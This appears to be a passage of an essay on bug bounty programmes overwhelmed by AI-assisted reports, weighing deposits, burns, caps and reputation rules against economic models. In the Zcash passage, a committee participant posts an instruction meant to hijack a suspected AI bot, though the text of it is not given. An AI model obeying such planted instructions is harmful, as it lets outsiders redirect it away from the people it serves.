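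The curl project announced in *curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026) that it would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July until 3 August. Reports came in slowly after it reopened, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 23 August 2026, but the team had a long queue again by 5 September, most of it from AISLE, according to his email of that day. In October about ten reports a day arrived for several days, according to his email of 24 October.

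curl now asks testers to report minor and medium vulnerabilities in public, where more people can help to assess and fix them. Attackers can read those reports too, a risk that Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts because the faults are not severe. The pace had eased by his email of 21 November, which counted eight reports in a week, none of them a confirmed vulnerability.

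A refundable deposit would not have prevented most of this work, because testers with valid reports would get their money back. It might also have punished testers who found real bugs. About 43% of the reports curl received earlier in 2026 described real bugs that were not vulnerabilities, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026). If the project had kept the deposit for every report it didn't confirm as a vulnerability, roughly half of the testers who lost money would have found a real bug.

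### Other bounties under pressure

In March 2026, HackerOne paused new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, the fund that had paid curl's rewards. It wanted to reconsider how the fund rewards finding and fixing faults, now that AI speeds up finding them.

The grants committee of Zcash, a cryptocurrency, also closed its bounty. In *Closing the ZCG Vulnerability Bounty Program*, the committee says the bounty uncovered important faults but also drew a growing number of duplicate and speculative reports, which engineers still had to treat with care. Testers can still report faults privately, but without a reward. One commenter warned that testers would now have more reason to exploit a fault or sell it elsewhere, which is a serious risk for software that handles money.

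Another tester replied that Zcash's maintainers had accepted four of the tester's findings, and asked who would decide on payment. The maintainers had told this tester that nobody consulted them about the bounty's rules. A participant who seems to sit on the grants committee then accused the tester of being an AI bot and posted an instruction meant to hijack such a bot. The tester called this unprofessional. Suspicion of AI can evidently alienate people whose reports a programme has already accepted.

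HackerOne regards curl as unusual. Its co-founder Michiel Prins told Computer Weekly that open-source projects have small teams and little protection from a surge in reports, while most of HackerOne's customers have help with triage. HackerOne sells that help, so it has an interest in making this claim. By its own count, valid reports of AI vulnerabilities have risen by 210%. This means a developer who blocked the surge of reports would lose real findings too, though the figure doesn't show whether the share of valid reports rose or fell.

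### Reputation, bans and identity checks

HackerOne lowers a tester's reputation when a developer closes a report as not applicable. Testers can escape the penalty by opening a new account, so it can't hurt them more than starting over would. That still worries experienced testers, who would lose the good name they have built up on the platform, but newcomers have almost nothing to lose.

Bans fail for the same reason. Stenberg also tried a form that asked testers whether they had used AI. The form worked for three or four reports, until people stopped admitting that they had. Ridiculing offenders in public helped somewhat more, but one of them told him it had ruined their professional life.

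Reputation seems to have worked better in the period when HackerOne's share of invalid reports fell from 54% to about 25%. Bad reports took more effort to produce then, and abandoning an account was a bigger loss for someone who had spent weeks building it up. An economic model by Laszka and colleagues compares rules based on accuracy with limits on how often people can submit reports.

A reputation threshold is stricter than a penalty because testers must have a good record before they can submit reports or earn rewards. This makes new accounts useless to spammers but also shuts out honest beginners. Readers of *Death by a thousand slops* proposed letting established testers vouch for newcomers, or letting newcomers put down a deposit until they have a record.

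An identity check would make it harder to escape a ban or a bad reputation, but it would also exclude people who need to stay anonymous, whom Schechter's market was designed to protect.

These rules would also apply to reports about model behaviour, because they concern the tester rather than the type of fault. But few people have a record of finding such faults, and a good record in website security is weak evidence that someone can judge an answer on biology.

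### Caps on submissions

Apple limits how many open reports each tester can have because amateurs using AI were sending it many poor reports, some about faults that did not exist (MacRumors, *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop*, 2026, relying on the *Financial Times*).

The cap also delayed a serious report. Bynario, a security start-up, used ChatGPT to find more than 50 bugs in macOS in three weeks, including one that could have given an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac. Bynario could not submit that bug to Apple because it had reached its limit after sending eight reports in 2025 and five in 2026. Apple has since contacted the company and is reviewing its findings. Testers can ask for a higher limit.

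A cap on how many reports each tester can have open at once gives a tester with many findings a reason to send the best ones first, because a weak report takes a place that a better one could use. It does not discourage someone with a single worthless report, so if a thousand people each send one, the developer still has a thousand reports to read. The effect also depends on how fast the developer closes reports, since a tester who has reached the cap can't send another until an earlier one is closed.

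curl has a similar rule for proposed changes to its code. Stenberg wrote in January that these caused less trouble than security reports, because about 200 automated checks filter them before a person has to look. By October so many people were submitting AI-assisted changes of uneven quality that the project limited each contributor to two open proposals.

Caps would be easy to apply to model behaviour. They might even improve jailbreak reports by giving testers a reason to combine twenty variations on the same trick into one report. But they risk repeating the problem Bynario ran into, which would be worst for testers who use AI to search on a large scale and find many real faults.

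### Working demonstrations

Google changed its Chrome and Android bounties in April 2026 to favour short reports that contain little more than a reproducer, which is a file or program that triggers the fault. Daniel Andrew of the security company Intruder told IT Brew that this makes sense because a worthless report cannot include a good reproducer. He said the change might exclude some kinds of fault, but he expected those to be less important.

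The invented debugger output shows that developers have to run a demonstration, not just read a description of it. Preferably, they would run it on a machine that rejects reports whose demonstrations fail before anyone reads them. A reader of Stenberg's blog suggested giving testers a temporary computer with curl installed and letting them file a report only after they had triggered an automatic alarm. Another proposed asking for a video of the fault, which an honest tester could record in minutes and a reviewer could check in about the same time.

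Requiring reporters to show how to reproduce a fault works best for faults in a model's answers, because the developer can rerun the prompt. It works less well when an AI agent fails only after a long series of steps on particular websites, because the developer would have to rebuild those conditions. It works least well for bias, where one bad answer proves little and the tester needs to compare hundreds of conversations. Strictly requiring a single reproducible prompt would therefore exclude some serious faults.

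### Lower rewards for minor faults

In May 2026 GitHub raised its standard for a strong report and began rewarding low-risk findings with merchandise instead of money. Other programmes may follow. In an interview listed in Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, discusses why routine medium-severity findings may pay less.

Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group, told Computer Weekly that rewards once paid for time and expertise, but AI has reduced how much of both a search requires. He argued that when supply rises, the price should fall. Katie Moussouris, who pioneered Microsoft's bounties, told the same publication that any payment can be enough when AI labour is this cheap.

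curl's experience supports Moussouris's view, since large numbers of reports returned when curl offered no reward. Lower rewards could still save a developer money, even if the developer had to read almost as many reports.

Token rewards for minor faults could also make exaggeration worse. If a minor fault earns a T-shirt and a serious one earns thousands of dollars, testers have more to gain by calling a minor fault serious. Stenberg says testers almost never understate a fault. More than 90% of curl's submissions in recent years fell below high severity on a quick assessment.

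Removing rewards for minor faults would change little in bounties for model behaviour, since most of them already pay nothing for such faults. Lowering the rewards for universal jailbreaks would mainly discourage the few people able to find them.

### Automatic triage and invited testers

Apple has begun to use AI to sort its reports, and HackerOne recommends combining AI analysis with human oversight. A scan of curl with Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a programme that searches important open-source software for faults, provides some evidence on what AI can judge. Of the scan's 45 findings, Stenberg's team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, so about 91% were real faults but only 11% affected security.

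That was a search for faults, not a test of triage, but it suggests AI is better at telling whether a fault exists than whether it matters. The same weakness would affect the triage of reports about models, where the hard part is judging harm. An AI triage system that misjudges harm might reject a dangerous finding without any person seeing it.

Some projects now rely more on testers they know. Stenberg asked AISLE for a full review of curl in late August after months of good reports from the company. By AISLE's count, 28 of the 29 findings it submitted that month were valid. Zcash's grants committee still funds security work by Least Authority, an auditing firm. Relying on known testers saves a great deal of triage, but the developer loses the chance that a stranger will notice something its chosen experts missed. Developers of AI systems already accept the same tradeoff in their private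 bounties.

Another of Stenberg's readers proposed a way to keep accepting reports from strangers. AI would reject the reports that seemed worthless, and a tester who disagreed could pay a small fee to have a person review the report. Most testers would pay nothing, since the fee would apply only to those confident enough to challenge a rejection.

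## How does a deposit change which claims get submitted?

Any charge on reports, such as a refundable deposit or the appeal fee that one of Stenberg's readers suggested, makes testers' decisions depend on how likely they think they are to be right.

How sure a tester has to be depends on the reward b, the deposit d, and c, what it costs the tester to write and send the report. Let p be the chance that the claim is valid. In an open bounty the tester spends c in any case and collects b with probability p, so the expected gain is

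p·b − c

and submitting pays if p is at least c/b. If the tester loses the deposit on any invalid report, the expected gain becomes

p·b − (1 − p)·d − c

which is zero or more when p is at least (d + c)/(b + d). If the programme never refunds the charge, the tester pays d even when right. The gain is then p·b − d − c, and p has to be at least (d + c)/b.

The table gives these break-even probabilities for a $100 charge and a report that costs $2 to produce with an AI tool.

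| Rule | Break-even probability | Reward $250 | Reward $5,000 | Reward $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open bounty | c/b | 0.8% | 0.04% | 0.004% |
| Deposit lost on any invalid report | (d + c)/(b + d) | 29% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Charge never refunded | (d + c)/b | 41% | 2.04% | 0.2% |

At a $5,000 reward, the deposit makes the break-even probability fifty times higher. Refunding the deposit for valid reports hardly changes that probability, because claims near the break-even point are nearly always wrong and would rarely earn the refund. The refund matters to people who are usually right. A tester with a 60% chance of being right loses $40 on average to a refundable $100 deposit, compared with $100 to a non-refundable one.

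A $100 deposit matters much more at the low-reward end of the table. With a $250 reward, it deters anyone who is less than 29% sure their claim will be accepted, which would include many honest testers with a decent lead. With a $50,000 reward, the top amount in OpenAI's biology bounty, a claim with a one in 200 chance of being accepted is still worth submitting.

If the adjudicator forgives nine invalid reports in ten as honest mistakes, a $100 deposit deters testers about as much as a $10 one. With a $5,000 reward, the break-even probability falls from 2.0% to 0.24%. A programme with Cantina's lenient rule therefore needs either a larger deposit or an adjudicator who is good at spotting bad faith.

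These formulas also use the tester's own estimate of the chance, which may be far from the true one. A deposit won't stop a wrongly confident tester from sending a first false report, and Stenberg thought many of curl's testers were wrongly confident. Academic authors make similar mistakes. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) cites a survey at a large computer science conference where the median author predicted a 70% chance of acceptance, although the conference accepted only about 25% of papers. Losing the deposit may teach an overconfident tester to check next time, but somebody still has to triage the first report.

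### A worked example

Suppose testers have 1,000 possible claims about an AI system. They have checked 50 of these, and each has a 60% chance of being valid. The other 950 are guesses, each with a 0.5% chance of being valid. As before, the reward is $5,000 and a report costs $2 to send. A valid report is worth $20,000 to the developer, and triage costs $300 per report. All of these figures are invented.

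In an open bounty, a guess earns its sender $25 on average and costs $2, so testers submit everything. With a $100 deposit, they would lose an average of $76.50 per guess, so they don't submit guesses. A checked claim is still worth $2,958 to its sender, compared with $2,998 in the open bounty.

| | Open bounty | $100 deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Reports submitted | 1,000 | 50 |
| Valid reports | 34.75 | 30 |
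| Value of valid reports | $695,000 | $600,000 |
| Rewards paid | $173,750 | $150,000 |
| Triage | $300,000 | $15,000 |
| Left for the developer | $221,250 | $435,000 |

The share of reports that are valid rises from about 3.5% to 60%, and the developer saves $285,000 on triage. It also loses 4.75 valid findings, about 14% of the total. Each would have been worth $15,000 to the developer after the reward, so losing them costs $71,250. The developer's net gain is $213,750, plus $2,000 if it keeps the forfeited deposits.

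The result depends on how much triage costs. An unread guess has a 0.5% chance of bringing the developer $15,000, so it is worth $75 on average. If triage costs less than $75 a report, the developer should want to read the guesses, and the deposit costs the developer more than it saves. Triage costs less than that for a programme that can rerun a prompt automatically for a few cents, but probably not for one that pays a biologist to judge each answer.

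The effect of a deposit depends heavily on how hard it is for testers to check their own work. The example treats the guesses as fixed, but a tester could check a guess before deciding whether to send it. Suppose a check always gives the right answer. In the open bounty, checking only saves the $2 cost of sending a false report, so a tester would pay just under $2 for it. With the deposit, sending an unchecked guess loses money on average, so a tester would pay up to about $25 to find out whether the guess is one of the few that will earn $5,000. If checks cost less than that, testers would check all 950 guesses and send the 4.75 real ones, and the developer would lose no valid findings. If checks cost more, testers would drop the guesses and the developer would lose 14% of its valid findings.

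### When testers can choose how much to check

Laszka and colleagues built this choice into their model of software bounties. As in their formula for a tester's gain, D(t) is the number of possible faults found in search time t, and Φ the fraction of them that are real. In checking time v, the tester can sort I(v) of the finds without error, dropping the false ones and reporting everything else. The number of invalid reports is therefore

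(1 − Φ)·(D(t) − I(v))

while the number of valid ones is Φ·D(t), however much the tester checks. Checking saves the developer triage at the expense of the tester's time, so the model's testers do none in an open bounty.

The model includes three rules that could change this. An accuracy threshold and a rate limit work like the reputation thresholds and caps that platforms already use. The third rule takes an amount δ from the tester for every invalid report. Laszka and colleagues call it a "validation reward" because they treat it as a higher bounty with deductions for errors. A forfeited deposit has the same effect on a tester's earnings. In practice, though, a deposit also works on testers who have never submitted a valid report and so have no earnings to deduct from.

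To compare the rules, the researchers chose numbers for the model rather than measuring them from a real bounty. A valid report is worth 10 to the developer, triage costs 1 per report, the tester's time is worth 1 per unit, and one in five finds is real. The number of finds is ln(10t + 1) and the number checked is ln(20v + 1), so each additional hour achieves less than the one before. With no rule against invalid reports, the developer does best by paying a reward of 2.07, and 80% of the reports it receives are invalid.

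The next table shows the results of each rule with the reward fixed at 2.07. Laszka and colleagues report the developer's gains, and the last two columns follow from their equations.

| Rule | Setting | Developer's gain | Change in valid reports | Reports that are invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy threshold | At least 74% valid | 70% | −24% | 26% |
| Rate limit | 0.2 reports per period | 55% | −34% | 6% |
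| Charge per invalid report | About 0.17 or more | 69% | −29% | None |

All three rules make the developer much better off but reduce the number of real faults it hears about. Checking adds work to each find, so the tester searches less. Under the charge, the tester's gain falls by about 43%, even though a tester who checks everything never pays it.

Testers start checking their findings before submitting them only when the charge, δ, reaches about 0.06, or 3% of the reward. A smaller charge leaves the developer slightly worse off, because testers search a little less and still submit everything unchecked. Once δ reaches about 0.17, or 8% of the reward, testers check everything, and raising the charge further has no effect because no invalid reports are left.

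The rate limit is the riskiest of the three rules because the developer's gain falls quickly if the limit is slightly too tight or too loose, and can turn into a loss.

In this model, triage costs nearly half as much as the reward, compared with 6% in the worked example. That ratio is plausible for curl, whose average reward was about $1,150 and whose team could spend a dozen hours on one report. It is much too high for Microsoft, whose average reward was $7,900, unless each report takes days. Recalculating the model with cheaper triage and the same reward of 2.07 shows that a charge high enough to make testers check everything pays for itself only when triage costs more than about a quarter of the reward. Below that level, the developer would do better to sort the reports itself, since one in five is real.

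### Testers who are bad at checking

Testers differ in skill, so Laszka and colleagues added a second type of tester who finds faults just as fast but initially checks them at an eighth of the speed. This time they looked for the best combination of reward and rule. The accuracy threshold improves the developer's result by 31%, the rate limit by 13%, and the charge by 52%.

The charge does best because it lets slow and fast checkers behave differently. Under a threshold, a slow checker has to be as accurate as a fast one or leave, while under a charge they can keep submitting some finds unchecked and pay for the mistakes.

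That payment goes to the developer and accounts for a good part of the 52%. The researchers don't report its share separately, but the model's equations give a best reward of a little over 4, about twice the original, and a best charge of about 0.6 per invalid report. At those settings, the slow checkers still send many false reports, which earn the developer money. If the charges went to a charity or to nobody, the developer's gain would be at most about 33%, almost the same as with an accuracy threshold. So the model's strongest argument for charging testers depends partly on letting the developer keep the charges, the arrangement most likely to distort the developer's verdicts.

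Laszka and colleagues warn that when rewards are low, all the rules, and especially the charge, may deter people from taking part. At the original reward of 2.07, for example, the slow checkers would start checking only if the charge reached 0.5, but they stop searching altogether at about 0.39, or 19% of the reward. No charge can make them more careful unless the developer also raises the reward.

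### What later models add

The model leaves out several complications of a real deposit scheme. Its adjudicator never makes a mistake, its testers can always afford the deposit, no two testers find the same fault, and every valid report is worth the same. Later models include some of these complications, but nobody seems to have combined them all in one model with a deposit.

*Crowdsourcing from Hackers* is an economic model of software bounties in which some testers might otherwise become attackers. It includes duplicate and invalid reports, which take up staff time that the company could have spent looking for faults itself. The penalty for these reports is a general "tax", with a loss of reputation as the main example, but a forfeited deposit would work in the same way. As in the older model, the penalty makes testers check more and search less. This makes the company worse off if its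 own staff are poor at finding faults and bad reports are rare or take little staff time to handle. Technology for handling bad reports more efficiently helps the company whenever it isn't too expensive, since testers can then keep searching.

A small AI developer with few adversarial testers of its own is close to the case where penalties do harm. A developer with a large internal team is hurt less if penalties lead outsiders to search less for faults.

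*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) extends a model from *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024), in which honest testers and attackers race to find the same severe software faults. It adds a cost of triage and a cost of taking part, which could be a deposit, an identity check or the work of preparing a demonstration. Only honest testers bear the cost of taking part, because attackers never submit a report.

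In the model's base case, a rise in the cost of taking part cuts the number of skilled testers from about 26 to 9. Each remaining tester searches harder, but the group searches less overall, so attackers find faults first more often. If triage were free, the developer's total cost from attacks, rewards and triage would rise by 9%. The more expensive triage is, the more the developer saves by receiving fewer reports. The savings begin to outweigh the extra damage when triage makes up about 13% of the developer's total cost before the change. This break-even point is higher for developers with more to lose from an attack.

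These results assume the developer leaves its reward unchanged. In this model, a developer that adjusts its reward freely almost never gains from the extra cost, because it could get fewer reports just by paying less. Oyama and colleagues concede that the recent flood of reports followed the spread of AI tools, not a change in rewards. curl's experience after it stopped paying supports this point.

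In the model, a charge that makes the developer less safe could still look successful. Each remaining tester has fewer rivals and so wins more often, which would improve the figures of a platform that tracks success per tester.

The model's main weakness for judging deposits is that it contains no bad reports. All its testers are skilled, so every one who leaves is a loss. They also all face the same cost of taking part, whereas the expected cost of a refundable deposit depends on the quality of the claim. In the worked example, a deposit would cost someone sending a guess $99.50 on average and someone with a checked claim $40. The model therefore includes the harm a deposit can do but leaves out most of the good. It may also make attackers too strong. In the base case they find most faults first, and weaker attackers would lower the break-even cost of triage.

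*Merchants of Vulnerabilities* sets separate rewards for severe and minor faults, and its less skilled testers look only for minor ones. The paper does not include a deposit, but the break-even formulas suggest that adding one would drive out the less skilled testers first. A flat $100 deposit barely affects someone seeking a $50,000 reward, but someone seeking a $250 reward would need a 29% chance of success to break even.

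The closest model of wrong verdicts comes from a different kind of dispute. *TAO* (2025) is a scheme for checking that whoever runs an AI model for a customer has run it honestly. A challenger who thinks the output is wrong puts down a deposit, and so does the party who ran the model. The loser forfeits money, and a winning challenger receives a share of it. *TAO*'s formulas include the chance of missing a real fraud and the chance of condemning an honest party, but not the deposit a challenger would lose if a correct claim were rejected.

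If adjudicators make mistakes, p in the break-even formulas becomes the tester's chance of winning the reward rather than the chance of being right. If an adjudicator wrongly accepts 2% of invalid claims, a guess with a 0.5% chance of being right has about a 2.5% chance of earning the reward. That is above the 2.0% needed to break even with a $100 deposit and a $5,000 reward, so testers can again profit by submitting many guesses. Wrongly rejecting valid claims puts off honest testers, who already complain about grading. Akgul and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, found that disputes over how companies grade reports are among the main difficulties for people who hunt for software faults.

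No model of bounties seems to include testers who are short of cash, but Lawford models a similar problem in academic publishing. Journals, like bounties, now receive many more submissions because AI makes them easy to write. In the model, each author has several papers and ranks them correctly. The journal can either charge a fee per paper or give every author the same quota, and it receives the same total number of papers under both. If the fee burdens all authors equally, it works better than the quota because an author with five good papers can submit all five.

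The fee's advantage over the quota disappears quickly when authors differ in their sensitivity to the fee. In the simplest version, where each author has ten papers and the quota is two, the quota gives the journal better papers once that sensitivity varies by more than about 15% around its average. Authors who hardly notice the fee send in weaker papers, while others hold back stronger ones. As the number of papers grows, the journal has to keep raising the fee to keep total submissions steady, and eventually some authors submit nothing.

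The comparison with bounties is loose. Journals keep the submission fee, whereas a tester whose report is valid gets the deposit back. In the model, every author also has more papers than the quota allows, which isn't true of people who send a bounty program a single worthless report. But the model suggests an advantage of caps over deposits. Under a cap, testers only have to know which of their findings is best, but a deposit requires them to judge how likely a finding is to be valid, which people seem to be much worse at.

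### How large should the deposit be?

A developer that knew its own costs could work out the right deposit from the break-even formula. If V is the value of a valid report and C the cost of triage, a claim is worth reading when p·(V − b) is at least C. The lowest chance of success that the developer should want to see is therefore

p* = C/(V − b)

and the deposit that makes testers stop at exactly that point is

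d = (p*·b − c)/(1 − p*)

In the worked example, p* is $300/$15,000, or 2%, and the formula gives a deposit of $100. The formula does not include any forfeited deposits that the developer keeps.

A deposit of $300, the full cost of triage, would be too high. It would make people who send false reports pay for the work they cause, but it would also raise the break-even probability to 5.7%. That would stop claims with a 3% or 4% chance of being true, which the developer would want to read. The threshold would be too high because the tester would bear the whole cost of a false report but receive only a quarter of the value of a true one.

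The cost of triage is a sensible upper limit for the deposit. If the deposit is larger and the developer keeps the forfeits, the developer profits from every report it rejects.

The right amount also depends on what kind of bad report the developer wants to stop. In the example, a deposit of about $24 would deter guesses with a 0.5% chance of being right, while it would take about $7,500 to deter claims with a 60% chance. Almost any deposit would therefore separate the two groups. Careless reports from capable people are harder to stop. In the model of Laszka and his co-authors, one unchecked find in five is real, so submitting them all unchecked remains profitable when the deposit is low. With a $5,000 reward, testers in the model would start checking their finds at a deposit of about $150 and check all of them at about $415. A $100 deposit could remove most of the junk from a programme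 without making its better testers any more careful.

Since all these amounts depend on the reward, a deposit should probably be a percentage of the reward rather than a flat sum. A break-even probability of 2% requires a deposit of about $3 for a $250 reward and about $1,020 for a $50,000 one. The $3 deposit would hardly cover the cost of processing it, while the $1,020 deposit would be a serious obstacle for a tester without savings.

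If the deposit is a percentage of the reward, the rules must specify which reward, because the adjudicator may decide on a different severity from the one the tester claims. Suppose a minor fault earns $250 and a critical one $5,000, and a tester has found a fault that is certainly real but probably minor. Without a penalty for exaggerating, the tester loses nothing by calling it critical. If the tester forfeits a $100 deposit when the adjudicator downgrades the report but still receives the $250, exaggerating pays on average whenever the chance that the adjudicator accepts the critical rating is above 2.1%. Raising that threshold to 10% takes a deposit of about $530. This is a good reason to base the deposit on the severity the tester claims.

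*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026), another model of academic publishing, gives some support to this idea. When research is hard to produce, an ambitious paper is a sign of a capable author, because imitating one isn't worth the effort for weaker authors. AI makes imitation easy, so ambition no longer indicates ability. In an example with two types of author, Achim finds that submission fees that depend on a paper's ambition can restore the outcome the journal would get if it could see authors' quality directly, provided papers are easy enough to produce. Bounties differ from journals, but a tester who labels a find critical is also making an ambitious claim that has become easy to write up.

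Few developers will know V or the chances behind the claims they receive, so they would have to pick a deposit and see what happens. Oyama and colleagues show that the deposit has certainly helped if the savings on triage and rewards exceed the drop in valid reports of severe faults multiplied by the cost of a successful attack. This test assumes the worst case, in which attackers find every fault that the deterred testers would have reported. In the worked example, the developer saves $308,750 and loses 4.75 valid reports, so the deposit passes the test if a successful attack costs less than $65,000.

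The test can fail even when the charge was a good idea, because attackers will not find every fault. The developer could measure the damage directly, but that takes much longer. In Oyama and colleagues' base case, a developer needs to observe at least 13 events to detect the fall in reports and at least 112 to detect the rise in successful attacks.

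## What has happened where testers had to put money down?

Bram Cohen, the programmer who created BitTorrent, proposed deposits because false reports were taking up his engineers' time. Cohen thinks bounty platforms filter reports decently but have to pass claims outside their expertise on to the company. He thinks even a fairly low deposit, such as $100, would probably make a huge difference.

He doesn't object to AI tools, and he would let a tester claim a reward for a real fault that an AI tool had found on its own. He suspects that the people who send mostly bogus reports put real work into training models to find bugs and into filtering the results, and that they are right often enough to keep going.

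If so, his refund policy would let many of them keep submitting claims. Suppose each claim has a 1% chance of being right, as in his example. If they lost $100 on every wrong claim, each claim would cost them $99 on average, and they would need a reward of about $10,000 to break even. But people who train their own models and filter the results are earnest enough to get a refund under his plan, so the deposit would stop only people who had made no effort.

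His suggested fallback, a non-refundable fee, would deter both groups. The evaluator could still return it as a favour, which he thinks is legal if the rules make clear from the start that refunds are discretionary.

Cohen concedes that any charge breaks with the traditional ethos of bounties and will make some people very upset, and that swindlers could set up fake bounties to collect the fees. He says there are ways to reduce these problems but doesn't describe them. He still thinks the situation is bad enough to justify charging, and he proposed it publicly so that others who want deposits can blame him for the idea.

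### Who charges, and when testers lose the money

The platforms and projects that charge for reports test cryptocurrency software, not AI. Many of their testers already have a digital wallet, so small payments are easier to collect than they would have been for curl.

Code4rena's *Bounties* requires a deposit of 25 USDC (about $25 in cryptocurrency) with every report. The platform returns the deposit if the report is valid, or if the developer marks the fault as one it won't fix. A tester whose report is invalid loses the deposit, even if the mistake was honest. Most of the platform's bounties accept only high-risk and critical faults, and testers have to include code that demonstrates the fault.

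At HackenProof, the owner of each programme decides whether to charge testers a fee, and how much. The platform counts a report as valid only if it earned a bounty, so a tester can lose the fee on a real fault if the owner decides not to pay for it. The platform may compensate testers in unusual cases. Refunds go to the tester's balance on the platform. HackenProof never refunds the fee in audits.

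Cantina refunds deposits for honest mistakes and lets its clients choose the amount. Its documentation has used both $10 and $100 as examples. Under Cantina's earlier rules, testers lost the deposit if they intentionally exaggerated a fault's severity, for example by calling an informational finding critical. The current rules take it for any over-inflated claim and do not mention intent, so a tester who honestly misjudged the severity might lose it too.

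Three projects use a burn instead. The Ethereum Foundation describes its own only as small. Since October 2026, the Firedancer project, which makes software that helps run the Solana cryptocurrency network, has required testers to burn 1 SOL, Solana's currency, for each report they want considered for a reward. They lose it even if the report is a duplicate, according to *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026). Anza, which develops Solana's core software, charged 0.5 SOL in a two-week contest in August 2026, a burn that Colosseum (2026) describes as non-refundable. The contest covered Alpenglow, a new way for the network's computers to agree on transactions.

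Sherlock, another testing platform, also takes deposits for bounty reports. It keeps the deposit if the bug was already public or an earlier audit had reported it. Sherlock's *Criteria for Bug Bounty reports validity* rules out rewards for duplicates. In Sherlock's 2023 audit contests, testers also had to put up 10 USDC to dispute a verdict, much like the small appeal fee that one of Stenberg's readers proposed.

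| Programme | Amount | When the tester loses it | Who receives it | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cantina | Set by the client; $10 and $100 in examples | Spam, low-effort or AI-generated reports, inflated severity, repeated abuse | Not stated | Not stated |
| Code4rena | 25 USDC | Any invalid report | Not stated | Not stated |
| HackenProof | Set by the programme's owner | Any report that earns no bounty, unless it is a duplicate; always in audits | Not stated | Refunded, except in audits |
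| Sherlock | Not stated | Bugs that were already public or in an earlier audit; other cases not stated | Not stated | No reward; refund not stated |
| Ethereum Foundation | A "small" burn | Always | Nobody | Charge lost, no reward |
| Anza's Alpenglow contest | 0.5 SOL | Always | Nobody | Charge lost, no reward |
| Firedancer | 1 SOL, about $100 | Always | Nobody | Charge lost |

Economists usually model a plain deposit, which testers get back when they are right and lose whenever they are wrong. Few of these programmes have one. Code4rena does, and HackenProof comes close. Cantina forgives many wrong reports. Under the three burns, even testers who are right pay.

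Code4rena's deposit is also small. With a $5,000 reward, a 25 USDC deposit and a report that costs $2 to produce, a tester gains on average by sending any claim with at least a 0.5% chance of being right. In the model by Laszka and colleagues, testers began to check their finds when the charge reached about 3% of the reward. A $25 deposit is that large a share only when the reward is below about $830, and faults serious enough for Code4rena's bounties probably earn much more. If the model is roughly right, the deposit discourages people from sending reports in bulk but doesn't make a capable tester more careful.

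Anza's burn of 0.5 SOL was even smaller relative to its rewards. The lowest reward was 315 SOL, for an attack that stops part of the system from working, so a tester needed only a one in 630 chance of winning to break even on the burn. For the largest reward, 25,000 SOL, a one in 50,000 chance was enough. These figures leave out the tester's time, which was probably worth more than the burn, since every report needed a working demonstration. Anza also kept the rewards locked for 12 months and could reduce them all if the winners' total exceeded the pool.

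Honest testers in the contest could also lose the 0.5 SOL charge because Anza kept changing the code while people were testing it. If Anza fixed a fault before a report of it arrived, the report no longer qualified, even if it described the fault correctly.

Only the burn programmes make clear where the money goes. They destroy it, which removes the profit from the fake bounties that Cohen worries about.

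Cantina might also be less lenient than it looks, because it keeps deposits for AI-generated reports as well as spam. Even the good reports curl receives now show signs of AI. If Cantina applied its rule literally, a careful tester who used AI to write up an honest mistake could lose the deposit, while someone who made the same mistake without AI would get it back. Under Cohen's plan, both would get a refund.

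### What the programmes have published

None of these platforms and projects seems to have published how many reports it received before and after it began charging, or what share were valid. Without those figures, the rules show only that someone thought a charge was worth trying. None seems to have withdrawn its charge either, which could mean that the charge works or just that keeping it is little trouble for the programme.

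On the form where testers pay the burn, the Ethereum Foundation warns that replies will probably take several days because of a large increase in reports. It may have written the warning when it introduced the burn, or reports may have kept arriving despite the burn. On its main bounty page, last updated in May 2026, it asks testers to allow up to a week for a reply and blames AI submissions (Ethereum Foundation).

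Besides paying the burn, testers who report to the Ethereum Foundation have to reproduce most faults on a small private copy of the network or with a test of how the network's state changes. The foundation rejects simpler tests that exercise only one piece of code. A careful tester might spend hours on this, and that time would be worth far more than a small burn. If reports to the foundation have improved, the requirement to reproduce faults may explain more of the improvement than the burn does.

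A reader of *Death by a thousand slops* argued that losing money would teach people not to trust AI-written reports. That only works if testers find out they were wrong. The Ethereum Foundation discards reports without replying if they are out of scope or lack a clear demonstration. Someone who paid the burn and heard nothing might conclude that the foundation was slow or unfair, and send the next report just as confidently.

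HackenProof has published figures for its whole platform, which combine programmes that charge for reports with those that don't. According to Ng, the platform received an average of about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter of 2026, 2.4 times as many as in December 2025, which suggests about 2,500 in December. The charges evidently did not stop the platform from growing, but reports to the programmes that charge may have fallen while the rest grew faster.

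HackenProof and Cantina could probably measure the effect of charging from their own records, since each hosts both free programmes and programmes that charge. Simply comparing the two groups would mislead, because the programmes with the worst spam have the most reason to charge. A programme that charges might get 10% valid reports while a free one gets 20%, even if the charge had doubled the first programme's share from 5%. The platforms would have to compare how much the share of valid reports changed in each group over the same months.

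### Firedancer before and after the burn

The best figures from before a charge was introduced come from Firedancer, which Jump Crypto develops. In a contest Jump Crypto held from 9 April to 9 May 2026, 162 testers sent 809 reports, about five each. BTC-ECHO's *Solana von KI-Meldungen überrollt* reports that these contained 127 distinct findings and that almost half of the valid reports were duplicates. Roughly 245 reports, or 30% of the total, were therefore valid. At one point 299 reports were awaiting assessment.

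That is a much better share than curl had in 2025, but the developers still couldn't keep up, partly because about 120 of the reports described real faults that somebody else had already reported. A refundable deposit would not have discouraged these duplicates. The burn does, because the tester pays it whether or not someone else reported the fault first.

Charging for each report takes money from testers who are right. If testers had paid 1 SOL per report in the spring contest and sent the same reports, they would have burned about $81,000. About $25,000 of that would have come from testers with valid reports, half of whom would have earned nothing because someone else had already reported the same fault. A tester can check whether a fault is real but usually can't check whether it has already been reported.

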